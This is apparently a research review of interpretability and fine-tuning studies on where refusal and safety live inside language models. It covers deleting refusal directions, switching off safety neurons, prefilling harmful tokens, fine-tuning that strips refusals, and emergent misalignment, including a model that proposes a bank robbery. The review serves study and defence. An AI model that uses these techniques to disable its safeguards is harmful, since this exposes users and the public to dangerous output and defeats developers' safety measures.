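A restaurant's waiters might pass most orders to the kitchen by word of mouth but send allergy warnings through a small printer. If the printer breaks, customers with nut allergies get nuts, while everyone else's dinner arrives as usual. The waiters still know who has an allergy, and the cooks still know how to leave out the nuts. The printer is a bottleneck. Breaking it shows that the warnings need it, but doesn't show that knowledge of allergies is stored there or that the printer does nothing else, since it may also print requests for no salt.

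Wei and colleagues' experiment shows that a small set of weights is *necessary* for refusal in Llama-2. To show that refusal is *localised*, they would also need evidence that it doesn't depend on much else. To show that it is *separable*, they would need to remove it without damaging anything else, and their results come close to that on six tests.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that safety and other learning use many of the same directions. This is compatible with a bottleneck, because teaching a model new tasks and teaching it to ignore its safeguards could change many of the same weights even if every refusal still depended on one small part of the model. They also did not test the scattered set of weights that Wei and colleagues found, since they built their candidates from the main directions of training updates.

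An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows why the bottleneck is not where the safeguard is stored. Further training can weaken a model's safety even when the examples are harmless, so they froze the weights most important for safety while training the model on ordinary instructions. After 100 examples, the model answered 94% of harmful requests with nothing frozen, and 89% with about two-thirds of the weights frozen. Freezing helped more when there were only ten examples, cutting the figure from 53% to 23%. The researchers suspect that the training created new routes around the old mechanism.

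This matters for anyone hoping to protect an open-weight model by locking its "safety weights", because locking the weights a safeguard currently needs may not be enough to preserve it.

### Does the region move?

If refusal really had a fixed location, different sets of harmful requests should lead researchers to the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, checked this for four ways of finding safety regions, including Wei and colleagues' method. They ran each search on ten sets of requests and measured the overlap:

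$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{parts on all ten lists}}{\text{parts on at least one list}}$$

An overlap of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Searches that selected individual weights or whole neurons gave overlaps between 0.28 and 0.72. The overlap fell sharply once the researchers removed the parts that ordinary tasks also needed. In searches for neurons, for example, it fell from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19. A method based on add-on weights from further training gave an overlap of 0.01 in one model. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of a method that looked for whole layers.

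They conclude that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods can't find it reliably. The second possibility should be taken seriously, because appearing on all ten lists is a strict requirement, and ten random lists of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. An overlap of 0.2 therefore suggests that some parts recur across the lists while many others depend on the choice of requests, but this is still far from a fixed component that a developer could lock or an auditor could inspect.

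### Safety neurons

Other researchers have searched for neurons instead of single weights. A neuron usually means one unit in a feed-forward block. It computes a number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed list of values by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. But Wei and colleagues use the word for individual weights, and some researchers use it for rows or columns in the attention blocks, so two papers on "safety neurons" may be about different things.

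In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the attention version to study why models are often less safe in languages with less training data. They tested Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B in English and six other languages, including Thai, Bengali and Nepali. In each language, they looked for neurons that mattered for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. More than 90% of the top candidates mattered for both, so most were not specific to safety, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

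Switching off the remaining neurons raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen answered, averaged across the languages, from 16% to 41%. In Llama, the share rose from 30% to 67%. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed these figures by about one percentage point or less. This is good evidence that the selected neurons contribute to refusal, but Qwen still declined more than half the requests with those neurons switched off, so it must have had other means of refusing.

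Some of these neurons, fewer than 0.3% of the total, were common to English and another language. The researchers describe them as a bottleneck through which safety training in English carries over to other languages. Switching off only the shared neurons raised compliance in the other languages from 18% to 28% in Qwen and from 34% to 41% in Llama. This effect is much smaller than that of switching off the full sets, so the claim that other languages rely "strictly" on English is too strong. Still, training only the English safety neurons on translated examples made the models safer in other languages and preserved their general abilities. Training a small part of a model can therefore strengthen a safeguard even if that part doesn't contain the whole safeguard.

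Estimates of how few neurons matter to a safeguard vary widely. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that one neuron can be enough to bypass the safeguards of models in the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. By the reasoning above, such a neuron would be an extremely narrow bottleneck, and most of the computation that recognises harm could still happen in the rest of the model. *Tripwire* (2026) criticises earlier searches for not controlling how many neurons they select by mistake, and for mixing safety neurons with generally important ones. Both errors make it harder to tell whether an intervention has disabled a safeguard or damaged the model.

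### When a small edit only looks precise

A small intervention can also seem precise because researchers compare it with a poor alternative. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) showed this for activations in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, but the lesson applies to weights too. They compared two ways of weakening refusal, suppressing selected features from a sparse autoencoder and steering the model along a refusal direction. They counted a success only if the reply was both harmful and coherent, because automated judges sometimes label gibberish as harmful.

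In Google's Gemma 2 9B, steering produced more harmful replies than the sparse method when Luo and colleagues applied both to the same layer. At the largest change they compared, steering produced harmful replies to 50% of requests and the sparse method to 21%. Steering also produced more harmful replies when the researchers limited it to directions that the selected features could represent. In an initial comparison, the sparse method had produced more, by 7 to 10 percentage points for the same total change to the activations, but there the steering was spread across every layer while the sparse method concentrated its change in one.

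The researchers did not run these fairer comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 27B, where the sparse method had a large lead over steering across all layers, so it is unclear whether that lead would survive them. On the smallest Gemma model, one judge rated 48% of the sparse method's replies harmful and coherent, while a second judge, which checked whether the reply fulfilled the request, put the figure at 1%. The model's performance in mathematics had also collapsed.

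No single sparse autoencoder feature worked as a switch for refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Suppressing the feature most closely tied to refusal led to harmful replies in at most 4% of cases, and useful control required hundreds of features together. This makes it risky to generalise from a striking result about one component, though it doesn't directly contradict the single-neuron result, since the models were different and a feature isn't a neuron.

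### Spreading refusal over more neurons

If refusal depends on a bottleneck, a developer could try to build more routes to it. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that this is possible. The researchers identified neurons important for safety in four models, then trained the models to prefer safe responses while gradually switching those neurons off. The models had to learn to refuse without them. The researchers then switched the neurons back on, so that the models had both the old routes and the new ones.

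They then attacked the retrained models by searching again for safety neurons and removing any they found. They scored the replies to 313 harmful requests on a scale from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a convincing harmful answer). In the neuron test, they removed neurons over five rounds and used the highest score each request received.

| Model | Neurons removed, original model | Neurons removed, retrained model | Refusal direction deleted, original model | Refusal direction deleted, retrained model |
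|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The training protected against deleting the refusal direction even though it never targeted that direction. The models also resisted ordinary jailbreaks better, with average success rates across ten types falling from between 42% and 69% to between 13% and 33%. The attack worked better against the defence when it used a second method of finding safety neurons, scoring 0.37 on the smaller Llama and 0.44 on Qwen. Tripling the number of rounds in the original attack raised its scores only modestly, to between 0.25 and 0.39.

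Some of the improvement came from the extra safety training itself. In Gemma, the same training lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52 with no neurons switched off, to 0.50 with random neurons switched off, and to 0.23 with the selected neurons switched off. This comparison is the strongest reason to think that the method reduces dependence on the selected neurons, though the researchers ran it on only one model.

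The side effects were small. The retrained models refused 1% to 4% of harmless requests, compared with 2% to 5% before retraining. Scores on four of five general tests changed by less than four points. Scores on the fifth, TruthfulQA, rose by 9 to 14 points, whereas Arditi and colleagues saw them drop after deleting the refusal direction.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko don't directly measure whether refusal is now distributed through the model. They infer that it is from the failure of attacks that exploit concentration, but a model might resist those attacks because its refusals had become stronger in some other way. They also leave out attacks that use further training, which got around the frozen weights in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

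### If individual neurons are understandable

All these searches rely on indirect scores to decide what a neuron does. Reading the neuron's function would be more direct, but many researchers had considered this hopeless because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata challenged that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* with the working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

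Other work supports parts of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

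Critics think the larger conclusion is premature. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models.

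Even if the optimists are right that neurons can be understood, that would not mean safety sits in a small part of the model. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually meant changing many neurons, although most of them had an intelligible connection to the fact. Refusal could work the same way. The difficulty grows with scale, because larger models use more neurons for each word. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that only a small share of neurons matter for any given word. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that as models grow, this share shrinks but the number of neurons that matter rises. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per word as the smallest.

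Readable neurons would be more helpful for determining whether safety can be separated from a model's other functions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that further training reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If safety training does the same, refusals would rely on neurons that already had other functions, which would explain why Ponkshe and colleagues found safety and other learning so entangled. Researchers could test this by selecting safety neurons based on what they add to the output, then checking whether different sets of harmful requests identify the same neurons and what else those neurons do.

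## Before-and-after studies: does safety training change abilities or cover them?

The experiments on weights mostly start with a finished model, so they reveal little about what it was like before its developer trained it to refuse. Other researchers have compared models before and after training. If a model stops doing something, the training may have erased the ability or only changed when the model uses it. The difference matters because someone may be able to uncover an ability that is still there, but would have to teach the model an erased one again.

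### A wrapper around an old ability

It is hard to tell what a chatbot has lost in safety training, because nobody knows exactly which abilities it had or how they worked. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by building small models with known abilities. In one experiment, they trained a model mainly to count the letter *a* in strings. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*.

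The model could learn to count *b*, or it could go on counting *a* and add one. If $f$ is the old ability, the second solution is

$$\text{answer} = g(f(x)), \qquad g(n) = n + 1$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper. A model with this wrapper still relies mostly on its old ability, although it appears to have exchanged that ability for a new one. Models that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining took this shortcut and failed on strings without the one-letter difference.

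Three tests suggested that the old ability had survived. Removing 5 to 15 neurons made the model good at counting *a* again and worse at its new task. The number of *a*'s could still be recovered from the activations with a simple detector. And when the model was retrained to count *a*, it learned faster than a comparison model that had only learned to count *b*.

The paper's abstract describes this recovery as taking "only a few gradient steps", which is an exaggeration for the counting models. They took between about 100 and 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for the comparison model, so in the slowest case having the old ability reduced training by only a third.

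The researchers repeated the test with small language models that write children's stories. The models first learned to write stories with plot twists, and then the researchers trained them to stop. Some versions still wrote plenty of twists afterwards, so the fairest comparison is with a version that had dropped to the same level as a model that had never seen twists:

| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
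|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained to stop | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first model had a clear head start, as expected if the ability had only been covered. But the exact figures are uncertain, because nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories.

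Training does not always produce a wrapper over a model's existing abilities. When Jain and colleagues trained a counting model with larger updates and removed the one-letter shortcut, the model changed which letters it attended to. Refusal training probably does offer a shortcut, because it targets how a model responds rather than what it knows. But the experiments did not test refusal, and they used models much smaller than a chatbot.

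### Training away toxic language

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied training that is closer to what developers do. They trained GPT-2 medium, an early language model, with direct preference optimization. This method uses pairs of texts, in this case one toxic and one non-toxic. It makes the model more likely to produce the preferred text and less likely to produce the other, while limiting how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

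Before the training, the researchers found neurons that pushed the model towards insults and swear words. The training cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, but it hardly changed those neurons. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after training was above 0.99 throughout the model.

The text now activated those neurons less strongly, because many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream away from the values that triggered them. To check this explanation, the researchers made seven of the toxic neurons easier to trigger. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and measures of general text quality stayed the same.

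As with a wrapper, the old ability survived, but the change was spread over many layers. Jain and colleagues could often find their wrapper in a few components in the later half of the model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the penalty for drifting from the original model, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

Later work corrected part of this account. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 and three larger models. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to the activations they had after training. This reproduced 24% of the improvement in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, so quieting these neurons does not explain most of the improvement.

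The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted in a way that reduced toxicity, and the others increased it. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the shifts that reduced toxicity, it fell further than it had in training for two of the models and nearly as far for the other two. The comparison favours the copied shifts, because training also included the ones that increased toxicity.

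Preference training barely changed what each neuron adds to the stream in any of the four models, so the original finding that it leaves the toxic components almost intact still holds. But the explanation that it works by quieting a few neurons does not hold in newer models, where the effect is distributed. That fits Ponkshe and colleagues' failure to find a separate safety subspace. These results are only indirect evidence about refusal, because avoiding insults is a simpler behaviour than judging whether to help with a request.

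### The first few words of a reply

The most direct before-and-after comparison of refusal is by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The researchers showed the same harmful replies to a pretrained model and its safety-trained version, one token at a time, and compared the two models' predictions at each position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

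$$D_k = \sum_w p_k(w)\,\ln\frac{p_k(w)}{q_k(w)}$$

Here $p_k(w)$ is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token $w$ at position $k$, and $q_k(w)$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives to the same token. The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. At the start of a reply, the safety-trained model gives 90% probability to "I", as in "I cannot", and 10% to "Step", as in "Step 1". The pretrained model gives 10% to "I" and 90% to "Step". The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Later in the reply, one model splits its probability 60–40 and the other 50–50, so the divergence is only about 0.02.

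Qi and colleagues found that the safety-trained versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B differed from the pretrained versions much more over the first few tokens than later on. They call this shallow safety alignment.

If safety training mainly changes how a reply starts, a model that has already started a harmful reply should often continue it. The researchers tested this by supplying the beginning of the reply. Llama-2's chat model normally gave almost no harmful answers, but it gave them in 42% of cases when supplied with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when supplied with the first 40.

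Conversely, when the researchers started a pretrained model's reply with a stock refusal, the model usually went on refusing. Depending on the phrase, this cut the share of harmful replies from 69% to between 2% and 16% in Llama-2, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% in Gemma. Pretraining had already taught these models how to continue a refusal, and much of what safety training still had to teach them was to start one.

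"Shallow" is a matter of degree. Even when its response started with 40 harmful tokens, Llama-2 avoided giving a harmful answer 43% of the time, so its safety training must have had some effect beyond the opening of a response.

There is a simple reason why training might concentrate there. The probability of a whole harmful reply $h$ is a product:

$$p(h) = p(h_1)\times p(h_2 \mid h_1)\times p(h_3 \mid h_1, h_2)\times\cdots$$

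If training brings the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero whatever the others are. The model then almost never gets halfway through a harmful answer, so training that scores the model's replies has few chances to penalise it for doing so. Human examples don't help much, because people rarely write a refusal that begins with harmful instructions.

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that the penalty for drifting from the original model rewards the smallest change that works. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the later words stay unchanged even when developers train on complete refusals, because once a refusal has begun, the model can already predict the rest, so the later words teach it little.

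Qi and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training Llama-2 on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. After this recovery training, the model resisted several kinds of attack much better:

| Attack on Llama-2 7B | Harmful replies, original model | Harmful replies, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42% | 3% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57% | 5% |
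| Automated search for a jailbreak, two sets of requests | 37% and 66% | 18% and 19% |
| Varied sampling of replies, two sets of requests | 55% and 84% | 11% and 1% |

After the change, an automated judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8%. The improvement against the last two attacks, which do not supply any of the reply, is good evidence that shallow training helped cause the weakness. But training the model on harmful examples could still remove its refusals.

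### Losing refusals by accident

Developers often fine-tune a model for their own purposes, such as answering customers' questions. In an earlier paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that this can weaken refusals even when the new material is harmless. They measured the share of harmful requests that got a reply with the worst possible harmfulness rating. After fine-tuning on one set of harmless material, that share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2 7B. Other harmless material had similar effects, with final shares between 12% and 24%.

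The researchers had no access to GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights and only supplied examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A customer could therefore weaken a safeguard inside a closed model without meaning to, and wouldn't notice unless they tested for it. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the damage, but the share of harmful replies was still about 20%.

The 2024 paper links this loss to the first few words of a reply. When a chat model was fine-tuned on harmful material, its predictions changed most there. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with a limit on how far those early predictions could move. Training on one ordinary task raised the share of Llama-2's replies that were harmful from 1.5% to 23.4% without the limit, but only to 3.2% with it, and the model learned the task almost as well. The limit also worked against deliberately harmful training, after which 4.6%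 of replies were harmful instead of 88.9%.

A company that offers fine-tuning could impose such a limit on its customers, but anyone training their own copy of an open-weight model could leave it out.

The accidental loss also varies widely between models. In the 2024 experiments, fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks raised Llama-2's share of harmful replies to 3.3%, 15.4% and 23.4%. The same tasks raised Gemma's from 1.8% to no more than 2.9%. So harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but it doesn't always. Figures for models from 2023 and early 2024 are weak evidence of the effect's size today.

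### Elasticity

Safety training seems easier to undo than to instil. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this is because models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they had after pretraining, much as a stretched spring returns to its original length.

The theory starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. If a model gives a text probability $p$, an ideal code can store the text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A text with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict a dataset therefore shortens the code needed to store that dataset.

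Ji and colleagues then treat everything the model learns from as one large collection to compress. It contains the pretraining data $D_1$, the much smaller safety data $D_2$, and a still smaller set $D_3$ from later fine-tuning. The model has limited room, so it can't store each dataset separately. Its predictions are an average of the patterns in all three, weighted by size:

$$p = \frac{|D_1|\,p_1 + |D_2|\,p_2 + |D_3|\,p_3}{|D_1|+|D_2|+|D_3|}$$

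Finally, Ji and colleagues derive that as $D_3$ grows, the code length for the safety data ($D_2$) changes more than the code length for the pretraining data ($D_1$), by a factor proportional to $|D_1|/|D_2|$. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

An invented example shows where this ratio comes from. Suppose 1,000 pretraining texts show an assistant receiving a harmful request, and it refuses in 10% of them. In another 100 texts, written for safety training, it refuses in 90%. A model that averages all the texts predicts a refusal in 190 of 1,100 cases, or 17.3%. This is 7.3 percentage points from the pretraining figure and 72.7 from the safety figure. The average is ten times closer to the pretraining figure because there are ten times as many pretraining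 texts.

Adding ten texts in which the assistant never refuses lowers the average slightly, to 17.1%. A small change like this affects the length of each dataset's code in proportion to the gap between the average and that dataset's own figure. The code for the safety data gets longer by 0.0115 bits per text, and the code for the pretraining data gets shorter by 0.0011 bits. By this measure, the model has moved about ten times as far from its safety data as it has moved toward its pretraining data.

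The example also shows a serious flaw in the theory. The formula ignores the order of training, even though the theory is about how later training affects earlier training. In the example, the safety data raised refusals from 10% to only 17%. Real safety training can make a model refuse nearly every harmful request with far less data than pretraining used, because it comes last.

The derivation also assumes that the probabilities in all the datasets follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large and most are small. Ji and colleagues call this the theory's main limitation. They also seem to have made a sign error. Their measure is a constant minus the code length, so an increase should mean better compression, but they interpret it as worse. The theorem therefore supports the ratio between the two changes better than their direction, and the claim that safety fades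 depends on experiments.

Ji and colleagues ran two main kinds of experiment. In the first, they saved copies of a model at several stages of fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Returning to an earlier stage was easier in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three kinds of data, although some of the differences were tiny. This fits the theory, but returning may have been easier just because the later copies had already passed through the earlier stage.

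The second kind tested what the researchers call rebound. They trained models on safe conversations, using more examples for some models than for others, and then trained them all on unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training started out safest, but they lost their safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

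The rebound result is more worrying than the theorem, which doesn't clearly predict it. In the spring analogy, a larger dataset is a stiffer spring, so more safety data should make safety change less under the same force. The researchers argue that a model with more safety training is further from its starting point and so can lose more. That may explain why it loses safety faster, but not why it should end up worse than a model with less safety training.

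They also reversed the experiment, training models on negative reviews first and then positive ones, and found rebound again. The effect therefore isn't specific to safety and may apply to any behaviour that a developer adds late with relatively little data.

### Pretrained models already refuse

Some pretrained models already refuse many harmful requests, although the evidence above suggests that developers add refusal on top of a pretrained model. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that three pretrained models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the pretrained models were distinguishing between the two kinds.

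In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, post-training seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism that was already there. The researchers took the refusal direction from each chat model and tested it in the pretrained version. Adding it raised refusals of harmful requests, and deleting it almost eliminated them. "Wrapper" is therefore a poor description of refusal training in these two models.

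One explanation is that the pretrained models had learned from transcripts of ChatGPT conversations, including refusals, which have spread across the internet since late 2022. Readers of the research also pointed out that developers now filter pretraining data and add artificial examples of instructions and answers, so a modern "pretrained" model may already have had some assistant training.

Kissane and colleagues therefore tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and it sometimes claimed not to understand. Deleting the refusal direction did not stop these refusals. They also tested Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public collection of text, and it refused 13%.

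So ChatGPT transcripts can't be the only source of refusals, although they may explain why newer models refuse in the same way before and after post-training. The exact percentages are less informative, because slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change how often a pretrained model refuses. For example, Pythia refused every harmful request when the prompt described the assistant as helpful and polite.

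These results seem to conflict with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that most of OLMo-3's refusal direction formed during post-training. The most likely explanation is that models differ. How much of a safeguard post-training adds may depend on how many examples of an assistant refusing requests were in the model's earlier training data.

### Reasoning models and deeper training

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that reasoning before answering changed the outcome less than one might expect in four open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The paper tested the idea that reasoning could make safety training less shallow by giving a model that starts badly time to reconsider.

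A simple detector was trained on the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request the model would go on to refuse and one it would answer, the detector correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time. The first token itself was almost useless for predicting refusal, so the information was in the activations before it appeared in the text.

The researchers also stopped the reasoning partway, had the model produce several final answers from that point, and checked whether they agreed. If a share $q$ of the answers are refusals, the measure of disagreement is

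$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about the value for a 95–5 split. The reasoning often contained apparent changes of mind about whether to help, but about 74% of them came when the outcome was already almost certain.

Turning the reasoning on or off left the usual outcome the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where reasoning made a difference, three of the models answered more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, and GPT-OSS refused more of both, so none of them got better at telling the two apart.

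Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision isn't necessarily a bad one, because many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. An early decision also differs somewhat from what Qi and colleagues meant by shallow. They found that safety training mostly changed the first words of a reply, while Ri and colleagues found that the outcome was largely predictable before the model had written any words. The model could still have processed the request extensively before deciding. But the newer result does undermine the hope that reasoning by itself makes safety training deeper.

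There is some evidence that models recognise harm throughout a reply, even if their training makes little use of this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful reply gets longer. The signal is hard to see in the words of the reply, but inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn makes it clear and makes the model more likely to refuse. This suggests that the model already has the knowledge it needs to refuse late in a reply, and that ordinary safety training fails to connect that knowledge to its behaviour partway through.

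Training can move the point at which a model decides how to respond. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and presents a method in which the model assesses a request, commits to a decision, and then replies. The effect of this training, measured with the same kind of divergence that Qi and colleagues used, is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision, and then fades. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change, so safety still depends heavily on that one point. But the training also made replies safer after a wrong decision, which changing only the opening words would not have done.

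## Training that changes character rather than refusals

Post-training gives a model a character as well as refusals, including its usual tone, its honesty and its concern for the people it talks to. A developer might remove every refusal without changing the character, or damage only the character. Much of the evidence on whether character is localised began with the accidental finding that training on a narrow task changed models far more than researchers expected.

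### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report that the training set held 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with vulnerable code.

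*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen model built for coding. It did not appear in two control conditions, one using secure code and the other using insecure code presented as educational. The second control is more informative because it changed only the apparent reason for writing the insecure code, which shows that flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect.

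Wang and colleagues reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked the models 44 questions and counted replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. When they mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice but did not appear until 75% for code.

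The rate of misaligned replies varies widely between studies. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. On 168 prompts outside the training subject, between 27% and 35% of replies were both misaligned and coherent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained a 32-billion-weight Olmo model on the same kind of medical advice and got 4.5%, though with different test questions.

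### Does the model take on a new persona?

Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them bad. Training on flawed code then strengthens the characters who would write such code, and these characters also misbehave in other ways.

An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is playing a helpful assistant and not a malicious one. Suppose also that the malicious one is twice as likely to produce each flawed answer. After $n$ examples, the odds in favour of the malicious character are

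$$\frac{1}{99}\times 2^n$$

Ten examples bring the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than helpful to about 10 to 1. But if the user wants flawed code for a class, a helpful assistant is as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the examples don't change the odds. That would explain the result of the educational control.

Reasoning models provide some direct evidence. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a different persona, such as a "bad boy". The misalignment spread even though the training supplied only a score for each answer, with no bad answers to copy. The researchers think the training may have reached a representation of bad character that the model already had. Anthropic's *persona selection model* offers the related view that human-like behaviour is largely a default in AI assistants that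 developers don't have to work to instil.

Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data misbehave more on some subjects than others, which wouldn't be expected if the training simply swapped one character for another. They tested six models, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and had another AI model score the replies to 822 prompts for "evilness". They also used each model's activations from before the harmful training to measure how close each prompt was to the training data. Closer prompts drew worse replies, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. The correlations are somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer, but the pattern held in all 12 combinations.

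Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They cite an average correlation of only −0.08 across four models instructed to be evil. But the correlations ranged from +0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo, where the instructed model showed about the same pattern as the fine-tuned one. So the experiment shows that misconduct fades with distance from the training data, but it doesn't rule out a persona that the model adopts more readily in some contexts than in others.

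### How one direction can affect many behaviours

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what had changed inside GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad answers, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. They call the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

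Adding this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behavior. The feature's activity also distinguished all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, which was too few for the 44 questions to detect any problem.

It may seem odd that a trait can show up in almost everything a model writes and still be adjustable along one direction. The residual stream makes this possible, because every later layer reads from it. Suppose later layers judge how strongly to express behaviour $i$ by taking a weighted sum of the stream, with weights $w_i$. Adding an amount $\alpha$ of a direction $v$ changes that judgement by

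$$\Delta s_i = \alpha\,(w_i\cdot v)$$

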